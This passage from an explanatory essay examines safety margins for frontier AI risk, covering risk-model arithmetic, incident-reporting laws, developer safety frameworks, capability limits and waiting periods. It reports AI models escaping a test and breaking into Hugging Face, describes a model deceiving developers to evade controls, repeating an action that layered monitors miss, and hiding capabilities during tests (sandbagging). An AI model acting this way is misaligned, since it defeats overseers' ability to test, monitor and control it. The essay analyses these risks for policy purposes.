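| The model can help design a dangerous pathogen | 50% |
| Someone tries to use it for this within a year | 10% |
| The attempt gets past the safeguards | 30% |
| The attack succeeds and causes a catastrophe | 10% |
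| All four | 0.15% |

Assessors place the result in a broad likelihood band instead of reporting 0.15 percent, because the inputs don't justify that precision. They combine the band with a severity level to get a risk level from 0 to 9, and the report card shows the highest level found.

Reporting the highest level keeps a serious scenario from disappearing into an average, but a margin ratio has to be applied to the total risk from all identified scenarios. Ten unrelated scenarios with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each add up to about 1 percent. A ratio of 4 adds another 4 percent, for a total risk of 5 percent. Applying the ratio to only the worst scenario would give 0.5 percent.

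Wisakanto and colleagues call for "ample buffer" against unknown unknowns, but none of these steps adds a buffer. They accept that no current method, including theirs, can completely address such risks.

Later work has clarified these difficulties but not resolved them. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* described AI risk modelling as nascent compared with other safety-critical sectors. In September, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios and nobody has an objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

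Risk estimates can be too low even for the listed scenarios. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, but AI capabilities tend to rise together. Suppose a cyberattack has three stages, and there is a 50 percent chance that a new AI system can carry out each one. If these chances are independent, there is a 12.5 percent chance that the system can complete the attack. If a system that can carry out one stage can carry out all three, the chance is 50 percent. Correcting for this takes a lot of data, since a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

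No one can check the answers against catastrophes that have not happened, either. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. If the models give different estimates of the risk but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, a developer can still act on that result. But models that start from the same list of hazards can give matching results and all leave out the same hazards, as banks' models can when they all use data from the same calm decade.

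### Working backwards from a tolerable risk

The division rule uses the same ratio to set a limit on the listed risks. If a government will tolerate a 1 percent chance that a model causes a catastrophe during its use, and the ratio is 4, the listed risks may total at most 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2 percent. A ratio of 1 would allow 0.5 percent, and a ratio of 9 only 0.1 percent.

Setting a limit requires a less accurate ratio than estimating the risk does. A regulator can choose 4 as a matter of policy, much as aviation regulators require a factor of 1.5. If the true ratio turns out to be 2, a model exactly at the limit carries a total risk of 0.6 percent, and the rule was stricter than necessary. If the true ratio is 9, the total is 2 percent, which is twice what the government wanted but still far below the total it might have accepted without a margin.

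So the rule can work even with a poor ratio, but it needs a reliable figure for the listed risks. By the rule of three, a track record could support a figure of 0.2 percent only after about 1,500 comparable models had run without a catastrophe. The figure would have to come from a PRA instead, which for AI might give a range from 0.02 to 2 percent.

A regulator could then require even the top of the range to be below 0.2 percent. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, and it fits Jackson and colleagues' view that setting thresholds may call for upper-bound estimates. It might also mean that no frontier model could pass. That may be the right policy, but anyone proposing it should state this consequence openly, because the choice of ratio would then have little effect on the outcome.

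The rule also gives developers a reason to list fewer hazards. Suppose a developer finds three hazards with a risk of 0.1 percent each. The total is 0.3 percent, so the model fails. If the developer leaves one out, the total falls to 0.2 percent and the model passes, although it is as dangerous as before. A regulator would need to set a minimum list of hazards and have outsiders look for omissions. It should also be wary of fixes that address only a listed hazard. Training a model to refuse questions about one pathogen lowers a listed risk and probably does nothing about the unlisted ones, whereas a tested way to shut the model down could help with both.

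### An ENID loading for AI

The insurers' lognormal formula does worse. If the records omit the worst 1 in 50 outcomes, the loading depends heavily on σ, the spread of the losses:

| σ | Loading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 470% |

Insurers can estimate σ from years of claims on similar policies, but recorded AI losses are mostly things like copyright settlements, fraud and bad advice. An actuary who fitted a curve to them would be treating a catastrophe as a much larger loss of the same kind. The result is also an average cost in money, which is of limited use if nobody could recover from the loss.

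Counting past surprises, as Lloyd's suggested for latent hazards, transfers better to advanced AI. A developer could count the dangerous behaviours that testers missed and users later found. If 6 of its last 10 models had at least one, it should expect about a 60 percent chance that the next model will too, although the uncertainty is wide because ten is a small sample. This estimates how often surprises occur, but not the chance that one will be catastrophic. Still, a developer can measure and publish the estimate, and others can check it against later models, which they can't do with a loading based on σ.

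### Learning from AI failures

Everyday AI failures are frequent and survivable, which are two of the conditions that let aviation correct its safety margins. Catastrophic failures should never become frequent, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that some might be irreversible, which would leave no chance to improve gradually.

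The other weak point is that AI systems change substantially from one model to the next. Launcher risk halved about every 40 flights, but the vehicles stayed much the same. If AI risk halved every 40 major models, a developer releasing four a year would need about ten years to halve it. But each new model can do things its predecessors could not, so the risk might rise instead.

Twice in 2026, people learned of a danger from advanced AI before a catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues recount that in April the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the threats from Anthropic's new model Claude Mythos. Other developers then tightened restrictions on their own models. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. These are single events, and a regulator needs a full record to estimate how common such events are.

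New laws should help to build that record. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Reports of near misses would be the most useful for setting a margin, but California's law covers few of them. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident it defines require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a loss of control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so it would count only if it fit the fourth definition.

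Investigators also have to know that AI was involved. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Estimating how many attacks would have happened without AI will also become harder as AI becomes part of ordinary work.

### Margins in developers' safety frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes how the company will manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

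The frameworks contain almost nothing on unknown hazards. Every company scored between 0 and 10 percent for identifying new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal some, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none committed to a process for finding them. Most of the frameworks cover two to four areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A margin for unidentified hazards has to be subtracted from a stated limit on total risk. None of the companies expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

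These scores measure what a company has written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write one of the frameworks it scored. Companies may have changed their frameworks since. Even so, a regulator could not have learned from any of the 12 frameworks how its developer allows for unlisted hazards.

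xAI's changes to its framework resemble the erosion of margins on bridges. A draft set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Stelling and colleagues do not say why xAI removed them, and there may have been a good reason, but a limit gives no protection if it is removed after a product exceeds it.

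Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Developers could already do this for some safeguards. If a developer's risk model shows that safeguards are adequate when no more than 1 percent of attacks get past them, a safety factor of 5 would lower that limit to 0.2 percent. By the rule of three, showing that the safeguards meet the lower limit would take about 1,500 test attacks without a success, compared with 300 for the original limit. Running 1,500 test attacks is feasible, unlike observing 1,500 models without a catastrophe. The test would cover only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of, but the margin would allow for attackers who are somewhat better than the testers.

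### Limits on capability

A developer could also leave a margin by building a less capable model than it knows how to build. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

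A limit on AI capability can prevent some hazards without anyone having to identify them first. If a catastrophe would require a model far better than people at planning or deception, the limit prevents it, whatever form it would have taken. It does not address hazards from models below the limit, including those that arise when millions of copies of a permitted model work at once.

A limit on capability also needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

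This number is easy to check, but two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do after further training and with access to tools. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer at a perplexity limit could make its model more capable by other means, just as a bank at its leverage limit can buy riskier assets. Like the leverage ratio, a perplexity limit would need to be combined with other rules, such as direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

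### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to use time as the margin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

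Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the proposals (Parekh 2026).

The benefit depends on what happens during the wait. Suppose a new model has a hidden flaw that takes an average of 90 days of use to appear, with the same chance of appearing each day until it does. The chance of seeing it within 14 days is 1 − e^(−14/90), or 14 percent. The chance rises to 49 percent within 60 days and 63 percent within 90 days. A flaw that appears only when the model helps to train its successor would not appear during the wait, because the rule postpones that use. Anthropic's commitment also does not protect against misuse by customers, because it covers only research to improve future models.

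The delay to AI progress may be short as well. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the proposal into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, repeated 60-day waits delayed superintelligence by about four months, and 14-day waits by 37 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, even one extra year would require a waiting period of nearly six months. The forecasting model is speculative, but the reason for the short delay does not depend on its details.

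Others object that this approach is too modest. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the sensible thing to do is stop the car. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

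They disagree about how much time safety research needs, and nobody has a history of comparable projects from which to estimate it. NASA, by contrast, could look at how late its earlier missions had been. A waiting period is therefore a protective rule whose length is a matter of judgement. The rule would be easier to defend if the law also specified what developers must test during the wait and what result would extend it.

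### A danger that adapts

Most engineering margins protect against hazards that do not adapt to them, such as wind on a bridge. People who misuse AI do adapt, and Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system itself can "discover and exploit previously unknown failure modes". They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic.

In the pathogen example, an attempt had a 30 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. Someone who can try ten different approaches, each with that chance, has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, which raises the risk of a catastrophe from 0.15 to 0.49 percent. Repeated attempts also weaken layers of protection. If three monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions independently, all three miss 1 in 1,000. But a model that finds an action all three miss can keep repeating it.

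This is a serious problem for any margin that multiplies a failure rate, but less so for limits on what a system can reach. An AI system with no connection to a laboratory's equipment cannot operate it, however long it searches, unless it persuades someone to connect it. Insurers and governments have also built workable schemes for terrorism, a danger that adapts because attackers choose their targets. These schemes cap what each party can lose instead of predicting the next attack. Defenders can adapt as well, and Jackson and colleagues recommend either building defenders' responses into the risk models or replacing the models often.

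The comparison with a passive load is weakest in testing. An AI system might hide a dangerous capability during a test, which is known as sandbagging, whereas a beam carries the same weight whether or not it is being tested. A larger safety factor on the test result would not correct for this, because the result might be unrelated to what the system does in use. Developers would need evidence that the system cannot recognise the test, or safeguards that work even if the result is false.
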